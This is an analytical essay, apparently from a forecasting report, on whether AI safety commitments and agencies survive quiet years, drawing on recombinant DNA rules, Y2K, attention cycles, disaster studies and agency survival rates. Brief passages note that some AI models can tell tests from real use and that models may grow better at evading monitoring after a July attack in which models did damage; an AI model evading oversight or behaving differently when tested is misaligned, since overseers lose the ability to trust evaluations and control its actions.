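Rules that slow useful work ought to be loosened when a danger turns out to be smaller than feared, as biologists have done before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up genes from a cancer virus and spread among people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California,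 agreed that most of the work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk.

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments outright. These rules burdened researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene travelled to Porton Down, a British government laboratory built for germ warfare research, to get the containment level the rules required.

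Meanwhile, researchers were testing the danger itself and found that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, survived poorly in the human gut. Specialists who reviewed the evidence at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. At the NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues tried to produce the feared result. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, but the mice did not become infected with the virus.

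The NIH made its first large cuts to the rules at the end of 1978 and loosened them further in the early 1980s. By then most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, though work such as cloning genes for powerful toxins still required strict review. The epidemic that people feared has not occurred.

The guidelines were first relaxed after only two and a half years. By the rule of three, a clean record that short is still consistent with more than one accident a year, so it could not justify the change. The experiments could justify it, at least for K-12. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial and international competition did much to drive the loosening and that officials took too narrow a view of the hazards. The case is therefore a good model of how to relax rules, but people still dispute how much of the change the evidence supported.

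For AI, the best-known argument on this side is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate the invention of an AI method from its adoption. A laboratory can produce a new model in months, but hospitals, banks and power companies take years to rely on it, because mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators already watch those industries. Most of the effects arrive with adoption, so society has time to notice problems and fix them. Whether a model does harm also depends heavily on how people use it, which a developer can't fully test in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and software security, and oppose restricting who may have powerful models.

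On this view, people should have expected quiet years, and a burdensome restriction supported only by an untested scenario should not become permanent. But the argument doesn't count against every safety commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty about the risks. Much of California's SB 53 would pass their test more easily than a rule letting officials block a release.

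The July attack is an awkward case for them because the models did the damage before any customer had adopted the main one, so slow adoption offered no protection. They could answer that OpenAI had failed at ordinary security, and that the remedies it announced, such as better isolation and closer monitoring, are mostly ordinary too. The disagreement is over whether such remedies will keep working as models get better at evading them.

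### When prevention removes its own evidence

A quiet spell shows only how low the risk is with precautions in place. Suppose there would be an average of 0.3 major incidents a year without safety commitments and 0.1 with them. With the commitments, the chance of five quiet years is 61%. If companies then take those years as proof of low risk and drop the precautions, the rate rises to 0.3 and the chance of another five quiet years is only 22%.

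Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, which people often call the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase in 1981 for a different idea, that a measure which greatly benefits a population may do little for each person who takes part.

The standard example is the Y2K problem. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so at the start of 2000 many computers might have treated the year as 1900. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Few serious failures occurred when the date came, and people have argued since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming.

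In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin was sceptical of the Y2K repairs because some countries and many small businesses had done little to prepare, yet had hardly more trouble than those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses depended less on computers, or used software that its makers had already fixed for everyone. They also point to faults that slipped through, such as a date-handling error at a Sheffield hospital that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

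Both sides may be right about different systems. If a system kept working without repairs, that is good evidence that repairing it would have been a waste, but it is weak evidence about a bank's payment network, where nobody tried leaving the fault in place. The paradox is also too easy to use as a defence, because anyone could cite it to keep a useless rule forever.

### Telling learning from decay

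Y2K engineers could avoid this argument by setting a test system's clock forward to 2000 and seeing whether it failed. The NIH team ran a similar test when it gave mice the bacteria that people feared. When someone relaxes a safety rule after a quiet spell, a forecaster can therefore ask whether anyone tested the hazard or only noted that no accidents had happened.

Suppose that in 2030 a developer stops filtering questions about dangerous viruses. If it first ran a trial in which novices using the unfiltered model did no better at laboratory tasks than novices using a search engine, the company has learned something about the risk, because a different result was possible and would have led it to keep the filter. If the company only points out that nobody has used its models to make a weapon, or says nothing, the commitment has decayed.

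This test is harder to pass for AI than it was for biology. The K-12 strain stayed much the same for years, so a result from 1977 still applied in 1980. AI developers replace their models several times a year, and a good result for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence than it looks. Any relaxation based on a test should therefore specify which models it covers and lapse when the developer releases a more capable one, unless the new model also passes.

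SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons when they change a framework, and forecasters can use those reasons. Under the model question on company promises, a developer that drops a safeguard fails even if good evidence supported the change. The forecaster should keep that score but record beside it the stated reason and any test result the company cites. If the company cites no test, the change counts as decay.

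## Estimating how fast public attention fades and whether policy follows

Public alarm helped produce many of the AI safety commitments now in force, so a forecaster needs to know how quickly alarm fades in quiet years and whether the resulting policies fade with it. Most of the evidence comes from older problems such as pollution, floods and oil spills.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs published *Up and Down with Ecology*, an article about how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reprints long extracts. Downs argued that public concern about most domestic problems goes through five stages, almost always in this order:

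1. **Pre-problem stage.** A bad situation exists and some experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events alarm the public, and people believe that a determined effort will soon solve the problem.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them would have to give something up.
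4. **Gradual decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually competing for their attention.
5. **Post-problem stage.** Attention stays low, with occasional revivals.

AI safety has arguably been through most of this cycle once. Alarm peaked in 2023, governments moved on to AI's benefits in 2025, and concern revived in 2026. But Downs said the length of each stage varies, so a forecaster can't use his theory alone to predict how much attention will be left in 2031.

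He also thought that only some problems follow the cycle. These problems generally have three features, at least to some degree: a minority, usually under 15% of the population, suffers much more from the problem than most people do; the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and the problem isn't, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

Catastrophic AI risk has the first feature in an extreme form, because nobody is suffering from a catastrophe during a quiet spell. Job losses and fraud could affect far more people, but anger about them might lead to policies that have little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities.

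AI also brings large benefits to many people. Developers and investors profit from new models, and users want them soon. When a safety test delays a release, all of them can notice what they lose.

It is less clear that AI will stop being exciting. According to Simonpoli's (2023) student guide to the theory, Downs thought a problem had to stay dramatic to hold public interest, because many people consume news as entertainment. New models keep AI in the news, but much of the coverage is about what they can do or how much money they make. People could remain fascinated by AI while losing interest in audits and test results. Downs's theory therefore suggests that concern about AI safety will fade, though it will probably revive more often than concern about most problems does.

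### What Downs thought would last

Downs wrote that programmes and institutions founded at the peak of public attention "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. On average, problems that have been through the cycle also get more attention and public effort than problems the public has yet to discover.

His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 to fight poverty. It still existed when he wrote, but President Nixon tried to dismantle it in 1973. A successor agency replaced it in 1975, and the Reagan administration closed that one in 1981. Head Start, a preschool programme that the office launched, still runs under a different department. A programme can outlive the agency that started it, which is one reason to score commitments with a successor rule.

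### Tests of the theory

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's ideas by counting 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. It recorded when the government created a body, closed one, or replaced one with another (a "succession").

Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. For the environment, 67% of all changes came in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood found that activity in five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport) was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a problem does not return to its earlier obscurity.

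That average deserves some caution. Their table shows that education had its highest count in the 1970s, the last decade in the data, leaving no later period to compare. They also left out housing, although it peaked in the 1940s. Housing showed no lasting rise, with 16 changes in the 1930s and about 16 per decade after the peak.

A change also doesn't necessarily show support, since closures count as activity too. Successions became more common after many peaks. In commerce, they rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. The British and American AI institutes received new names and mandates in 2025, which fits this pattern, although these changes came much sooner.

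Peters and Hogwood tested whether government followed public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of 12 policy areas, and in the following decade in four. It peaked before public concern only in welfare. This suggests that policy responds to attention or at least moves with it, but data by decade can't show what happens over five quiet years.

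Polls on the environment, the subject Downs wrote about, only partly support his account. The sociologist Riley Dunlap reviewed surveys from 1965 to 1990 and found that concern declined in the 1970s, then rose through the 1980s to record levels. The Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon created in 1970, survived the decline.

A 2015 handbook chapter by Kuhika Gupta and Hank Jenkins-Smith reassesses Downs and traces his influence on research into how problems reach the political agenda. One of the main works in that field, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), follows news coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. It finds that a surge of attention often leaves behind institutions that shape policy for decades. The result depends on whether the attention is enthusiastic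 or critical. Enthusiasm for nuclear power after the Second World War produced bodies that promoted it, and later criticism broke up the arrangements that had protected the industry. A government body created out of excitement about AI could therefore last for decades without doing much for safety.

### When an event changes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and congressional testimony to measure how each kind of event changed the agenda.

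Birkland found that the effect depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers had long worked together on earthquake safety, so they could bring proposals to Congress after an earthquake. There was no comparable group of advocates for hurricane safety, and discussion after hurricanes focused more on relief. Environmental groups and legislators had already argued about oil-spill liability for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, ending more than a decade of deadlock.

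AI safety now looks more like earthquakes than hurricanes in this respect. It has research groups, campaigners and draft bills, so a response would probably be ready if an incident happened. But the industry has its own lobbyists, who keep working when the public stops watching. The legal scholar John Coffee has described this pattern in financial reform.

### How quickly people forget a flood

Flood insurance purchases are one of the best measures of how long a disaster changes behaviour. American homeowners decide every year whether to buy the insurance, and the federal government sets the price, which does not rise because a home has flooded. A change in purchases after a flood is therefore a reasonable sign that people have become more or less worried.

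*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) tracked flood insurance policies in more than 10,000 American communities from 1990 to 2007. In the year of a large flood, the number of policies per person rose 8% from the year before. The increase peaked at 9% a year later and then steadily declined, but it remained statistically distinguishable from zero for nine years.

This is enough for a rough half-life, the time it takes for half the effect to disappear. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every year, its size t years after the peak is

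9% × (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>

where h is the half-life in years. The calculation also needs a later value. "Indistinguishable from zero" does not mean exactly zero, and an effect that halves repeatedly never gets there anyway. Suppose that 2% remained ten years after the flood, which is nine years after the peak. The effect has then fallen by a factor of 4.5. Since 4.5 is about 2<sup>2.17</sup>, it has halved 2.17 times in nine years, and the half-life is 9 / 2.17, or about 4.1 years.

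| Assumed effect ten years after the flood | Half-life | Share of the peak left five years after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 years | 30% |
| 2% | 4.1 years | 43% |
| 3% | 5.7 years | 54% |

A straight-line decline gives a similar answer. If the effect fell from 9% to zero over nine years, half of it would be gone after four and a half years.

If concern about AI peaked when the companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and if it fades like this, between 28% and 53% of the increase would remain at the end of 2031. Much of the political pressure would be gone by then, but forecasters would have reason to expect some of it to last more than a year or two.

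Alarm about AI could fade faster, because most people learn about AI incidents from the news. Gallagher also studied communities that were not flooded but shared a local television market with communities that were. Insurance purchases there rose only about a third as much as in the flooded communities, and the effect lasted six years. The rise was about the same whether or not the flooded area had a flood history similar to theirs.

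Purchases also followed almost the same path after expensive floods as after cheaper ones. But all these floods were serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration, so the result doesn't show that a small AI incident or a near miss would have as much effect as a large incident.

Attention may fade because residents forget the flood, or because people who remember it move away and newcomers know nothing about it. Gallagher found mixed evidence for the second explanation. Purchases fell faster in communities with growing populations, but counties with more people moving in did not show a clearly different pattern. Staff at an AI company or a ministry who lived through an alarm may likewise forget it or leave.

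### Why voters reward rescue more than prevention

Concern can also last without winning votes for politicians who fund safety. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 counties and similar areas. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or training for firefighters.

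Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over the long run. Politicians still had little electoral reason to spend the money.

They suggested several explanations. Relief mostly goes directly to individuals, while preparedness is a shared benefit that people rarely see. The benefit may also arrive after the politician who funded it has left office, and voters may care more about the present than the future. Voters also can't see the damage that the spending prevented, a problem known as the prevention paradox. Almost all of these explanations also apply to AI testing.

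The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than earlier research suggested, and that legislators could win votes by offering it. Both findings could be true if voters like preparedness when someone raises it but don't notice which politicians paid for it. In that case, an official who publicises the results of AI tests has a better chance of defending the budget than one who keeps them confidential.

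### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Quiet years could let concern fade and also make the people who raised the alarm look foolish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI governance, warned of this in 2023. Leading scientists, company heads and politicians had begun to talk publicly about human extinction, and many listeners thought they meant soon. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI capable of such harm was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 people might remember the panic of 2023 as an embarrassment, just as the real danger was approaching and advocates needed their support again.

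He recommended saying openly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and explaining why some decisions can't wait until the date is clear. He also advised safety advocates to work with people concerned about AI's present harms, who might look more credible after a few years without a catastrophe.

One reply is that AI will keep improving in the meantime, so people will see its power and have little reason to laugh at early warnings. So far, events have supported this reply. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, made the warnings of 2023 look less fanciful. But if people use impressive AI every day and it mostly helps them, they may decide that the pessimists were wrong.

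Concern about nuclear war and climate change has lasted for decades without the worst outcome, though it has risen and fallen sharply. The movement against nuclear weapons weakened considerably after the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, then became strong again in the early 1980s. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from about a quarter in 2011 to 45% in 2017. But military crises, heatwaves and storms regularly reminded people of these dangers, so the two cases are less useful for forecasting concern in years when nothing alarming happens.

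Tornado warnings provide more direct evidence, since about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. This is consistent with people ignoring warnings after repeated false alarms.

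Other studies found little sign of it. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state and then struck elsewhere. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated the next time. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that residents' beliefs about how common false alarms were did not match the actual rate in their county. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

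The casualty figures measure actual harm, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The surveys depend on what people say they did or would do. Together, the two sources suggest that false alarms can reduce trust without destroying it. A warning about AI, however, may remain unresolved for 20 years, while a tornado warning proves right or wrong within about an hour.

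A correct warning will often look false. Someone who correctly estimated 0.1 major incidents a year would probably see none by the end of 2031, and critics could accuse them of raising a false alarm. Publishing the probability and the end date in advance makes that accusation easier to answer.

Proposed rules can cause the same trouble as predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, suggested strict duties for models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta had already used more than that to train Llama 2, which was available for download. The proposal was a precaution and did not predict that such models would cause a disaster, but people who later see them do little harm may remember it as a prediction.

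### The dispute over warning shots

Some people who work on AI safety expect a "warning shot" to solve the problem of fading attention. They mean an AI incident that does limited harm but frightens people into acting before something worse happens. The term overlaps with Birkland's "focusing event", but people who use it also hope that the response will be the right one.

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is a mistake. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. Hospitals might first blame a power cut or a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have moved on. Elmore concludes that campaigners must persuade people beforehand. Her job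 gives her a reason to favour that conclusion, but it is consistent with Birkland's findings on prepared groups.

Critics of the warning-shot idea added conditions in 2026. The event would have to be sudden, clearly due to AI, and early enough to leave time for a response. It would also have to make people want limits on AI, which is far from certain. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, governments may decide they need more AI for defence. After an engineered pandemic, investigators might never establish whether AI had helped, just as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

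Cyberattacks from before the current generation of AI show how much reactions can vary. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression on the wider public. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline as a precaution. No one died, but the shutdown disrupted daily life, and drivers queued for petrol across the southeastern United States. Within weeks the federal government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, which it has renewed repeatedly since.

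Other writers argued in 2026 that governments don't need a disaster to take AI risk seriously. They said that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, and that politicians may react differently to a danger that threatens their own lives. They thought the main obstacle was that people had not yet paid attention or understood the argument, and that both could change without casualties. The nuclear example is weaker than it first appears because governments rushed to build the bomb before they tried to control it.

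The events of 2026 count against the strongest claims on both sides. The June executive order and the September Accord both followed alarms in which nobody died, so quick action does not require a disaster. But both measures rely on voluntary cooperation, and neither has yet been through a quiet year.

### Concern and priority in the polls

Polls about AI measure at least two things: whether people are worried about it, and whether they care enough to vote on it. The share of people who are worried can stay high while the share who vote on the issue stays close to zero.

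The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming widely known and leading researchers were signing public warnings. It then hardly moved for two years, but that is too short a time to tell slow fading from none. If the increase had faded with the 4.1-year half-life found for floods, concern would have been about 48% in mid-2025. The difference from the actual 50% is small enough to be sampling error.

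The Pew question also covers jobs, privacy and everything else people dislike about AI, so answers could stay steady even if concern about catastrophes fell. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

Through 2025, however, few Americans considered AI the country's most important problem. When Gallup asked them to name that problem in their own words, the same question Peters and Hogwood used, typically 1% or fewer mentioned AI or advancing technology, far behind the economy, immigration and the quality of government. These polls predate the alarms of 2026, so the current figure may be higher.

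The priority question is probably the better guide to whether safety commitments will survive. An official who cuts a popular testing programme's budget by 10% a year is unlikely to lose many votes over it, even if half the country says it is worried about AI. Closing the programme may cause a backlash, though, even if few voters had been thinking about AI.

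## Finding survival rates for laws and agencies, with and without expiry dates

Concern about AI may fade within a few years, but laws and agencies can outlast the concern that produced them, and historical records show how often they do. A forecaster has to choose a starting assumption before using those records, and two American law professors who study reforms passed after financial crises would choose opposite ones. John Coffee of Columbia expects such reforms to weaken once the public stops watching. Roberta Romano of Yale thinks they are so hard to undo that Congress should give them expiry dates.

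### Why Coffee expects reforms to erode

Coffee builds on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. A bank that could lose $500 million from a new rule has good reason to hire lobbyists. A hundred million taxpayers who might each lose $100 in a bank rescue have little reason to organise, although their combined loss would be $10 billion. So in ordinary times the small, organised group tends to win.

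A crisis briefly changes this. Ambitious politicians organise the angry public, and the legislature passes a strong law. Public attention then moves on, but the industry keeps lobbying. Coffee argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that regulators then implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. He calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

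The cycle can take a few years or several decades. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces it back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when shares in a British trading company soared and then collapsed. That example fits poorly because Parliament passed its restrictions on new companies in June, while the shares were still rising. The American laws that followed the 1929 stock market crash are a better example, and they stayed largely intact for about 50 years. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 after the global financial crisis, but regulators and legislators began to loosen it within a few years, most visibly for mid-sized banks in 2018.

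Coffee suggests several reasons for the difference. The 1929 crash had more vivid villains, and the laws that followed targeted them. The 2010 rules dealt with systemic risk, the danger that one large bank's failure will bring down others, and few voters understand that risk. Loosening the rules also promised easier loans, which appeal to both left and right. Even the groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, so Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk "a political orphan".

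Europe was slower than the United States to pass reforms after 2008, but by 2018 it had not begun to undo them. Coffee thinks this is because no single party or leader can take control of the European Union, so lobbyists can't win by persuading one. If he is right, the EU's AI Act should be weakened more slowly than American rules. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI.

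### Why Romano expects them to pile up

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* starts with the same burst of legislation. Legislators have to be seen acting before anyone understands what caused the crisis, so they reach for ready-made proposals, which interest groups have often been promoting for years as solutions to other problems. Banks then change their behaviour in response to the new rules in ways nobody can predict, so some of the rules turn out to be mistakes.

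Correcting those mistakes is difficult because a repeal needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The rules stay, and the next crisis adds more. Romano calls this the "iron law of financial regulation".

The two scholars even read the same case differently. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls, a cost that was especially heavy for small companies. Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms. Coffee says regulators and legislators quickly cut back the audit requirement.

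Romano also disputes Coffee's account of the competing groups. She argues that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on financial rules all the time, and that businesses often disagree with one another. Her argument is stronger for corporate governance, where those groups have clear interests, than for systemic risk.

Romano later tested the iron law with data in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2024). She classed ten of 25 important federal banking laws as crisis-driven, because Congress passed them during a crisis or within two years of its end. She then counted words that impose binding constraints, such as "shall" and "must", in federal banking regulations. The count grew by an average of 17% in the year after a crisis-driven law, compared with 3% after other laws. The comparison covers only 17 laws, because she left out those that followed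 one another too closely to separate their effects.

The count rose by 11% to 12% a year around the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis, but by only 2% a year around the savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991, when many American mortgage lenders failed.

### What would settle the dispute

Most of Romano's test covers the first two years after a law passes, when Coffee also expects a surge of rules. Her results for calmer periods are more useful for judging their disagreement. Between 1996 and 2006, the word count of the rules grew by about 10% overall. It fell in the late 1990s, after Congress had passed deregulatory laws, but by the early 2000s it had exceeded its earlier peak.

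This is good evidence against frequent repeal, but it can't rule out the earlier stages of Coffee's cycle. Romano acknowledges that word counts can miss deregulation through lax enforcement. The same decade ended in the 2008 crisis, which the US government's inquiry blamed partly on regulators who had failed to use their powers.

A better test would track each provision of a crisis law through the quiet years that follow, recording its text, the number of enforcement cases and staff, and any exemptions. Coffee's theory predicts that enforcement will decline before the text changes, that provisions protecting unorganised people will weaken first, and that crisis laws will erode faster than laws passed in calm times. Romano's theory predicts that provisions will stay in force and keep imposing costs even after good evidence shows that they don't work.

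The test should also record whether anyone had studied a rule's effects before regulators relaxed it. If someone usually had, Coffee's cycle would look more like learning than decay.

No one appears to have done this for a large sample of laws. For now, the evidence favours Romano on whether laws stay on the books, while Coffee gives the more plausible account of whether they stay effective. A forecaster can therefore start by assuming that a law will probably stay on the books, and estimate separately whether anyone will enforce it.

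### From yearly risk to five-year survival

Studies of agencies and programmes usually report a hazard rate, the chance that something still alive at the start of a year ends during that year. If the rate is h and stays constant, the chance of lasting five years is

(1 − h)<sup>5</sup>

At 5% a year, the chance is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. At 15%, it is only 44%.

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923, 27 had disappeared by 1973, which is 15%, or about 0.3% a year. But Kaufman missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also looked only at agencies inside the main executive departments, many of which performed core state functions.

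Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the first problem by following every federal agency created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory, research and a few other bodies. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, as given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article says 62%. The data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), so the average hazard rate was 251 / 6,550, or 3.8% a year. At that rate, 82% of agencies would last five years.

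### What makes an agency more likely to end

Politics had a large effect on these rates. Lewis found that an agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president's party differed from the one in office when the agency began, and about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The risk more than tripled when control passed completely from one party to the other. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, so CAISI is at a disadvantage as long as it has no law of its own.

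A forecaster can build such effects into the formula by giving each year its own rate. Suppose an agency has a 4% yearly risk under a friendly president and a 6.7% risk under an unfriendly one. Its chance of surviving five friendly years is 82%. Its chance of surviving two friendly years and three unfriendly ones is 0.96² × 0.933³, or 75%.

Crisis laws may be especially exposed to this kind of turnover. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* finds that such laws tend to pass when Congress is more liberal and the media are paying more attention to banking. Later Congresses will often be less sympathetic to them.

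Risk also changes with age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) studied 398 of the same agencies, excluding those that the government had meant to be temporary, and found that the risk started low, peaked around the fifth year, and then mostly fell. Political scientists had previously thought that an agency was most vulnerable at birth and became safer every year as it gathered supporters.

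Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to learning. Politicians can't tell at first whether a new agency will do its job, and they learn mainly from rare and visible failures. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so they wait for more evidence. By about the fifth year they have seen enough to close some of the bad ones, and the agencies that remain have done better. Carpenter and Lewis also found that closures were less common when the government had a large deficit. A closure may cost more at first than it saves, though politicians often defend closures as a way to save money.

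Britain and the United States both announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. If the pattern holds for them, they will be at greatest risk of being shut down around 2028.

An agency with few organised supporters is easier to close. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived because an active network of organisations defended it. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress technical advice, and some Republicans thought it had strayed too far into subjects such as health care. Republicans closed it in 1995, within a year of winning control of both chambers.

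Good performance may do little to protect an agency. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that those that missed their targets were no more likely to end. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies were getting close media attention. A quiet spell could reduce this risk for a testing body, because a minister gains little from abolishing something that nobody is watching.

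### Bodies founded in a crisis

The closest match for commitments made in alarm may be the agencies of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Great Depression. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936. Nineteen of them (30%) lasted five years or less, a loss of about 7% a year. Few of the 63 ended in middle age, and sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Securities and Exchange Commission.

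Political opponents closed few of them. Of the bodies that ended, 83% did so while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress. Some had been set up to provide emergency relief and were no longer needed once the economy recovered, so the 7% rate is somewhat too high for a body whose job is to prevent future disasters.

The legal basis mattered here too. The 25 bodies created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 years for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average. Bodies that still existed in 2007 were counted only up to that year, so the final gap may be wider.

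### Federal programmes and major laws

An agency usually runs several programmes, and Congress can end one without closing the agency. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. A speaker in a discussion published by the Niskanen Center said they found that, in each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and a 1% chance of ending outright. About 15% of programmes had ended within 20 years. Programmes that survived their first decade were much safer after that.

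Programme spending fell by about 4% when the party that had previously held the majority lost 10% of its seats, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. A programme could therefore shrink after several such losses without being counted as terminated.

| Study | What it counted | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|
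| Kaufman | Endings among 175 agencies alive in 1923 | 0.3% | 98% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Programmes ended outright in their first decade | 1% | 95% |
| Lewis | Endings among 426 agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 3.8% | 82% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Programmes ended or substantially changed in their first decade | 4–5% | 77–82% |
| Boin and colleagues | Endings among 63 New Deal bodies in their first five years | 7% | 70% |

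Congress rarely repeals major laws outright, and amends them far more often. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) followed major federal laws passed since the 1950s and found that political conditions when a law passed, such as divided government, affected how soon Congress significantly changed it. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied repeals of major laws from 1877 to 2012 and found that repeal was most likely when a united party took power after a long time in the minority.

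Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so their frequency is a poor measure of decay. For a state AI law, a reasonable starting range for the chance of outright repeal is 1% to 4% a year. That range doesn't account for preemption, because few of the laws and programmes in these studies faced a higher level of government that could override them.

### What these rates leave out

All the agency studies record when an agency formally ended, so they miss agencies that still exist but have lost the money or staff to do their work. Carpenter and Lewis mention such cases in a footnote, with the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as possible examples. They set them aside because they think they are rare and often come shortly before a formal closure, but they give no count.

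A forecast based only on closure rates could greatly overestimate how many testing bodies will still be able to do their job. Suppose 5% close each year, and another 10% stay open but lose that ability. After five years, 77% would still be open, but only 44% could still do their job.

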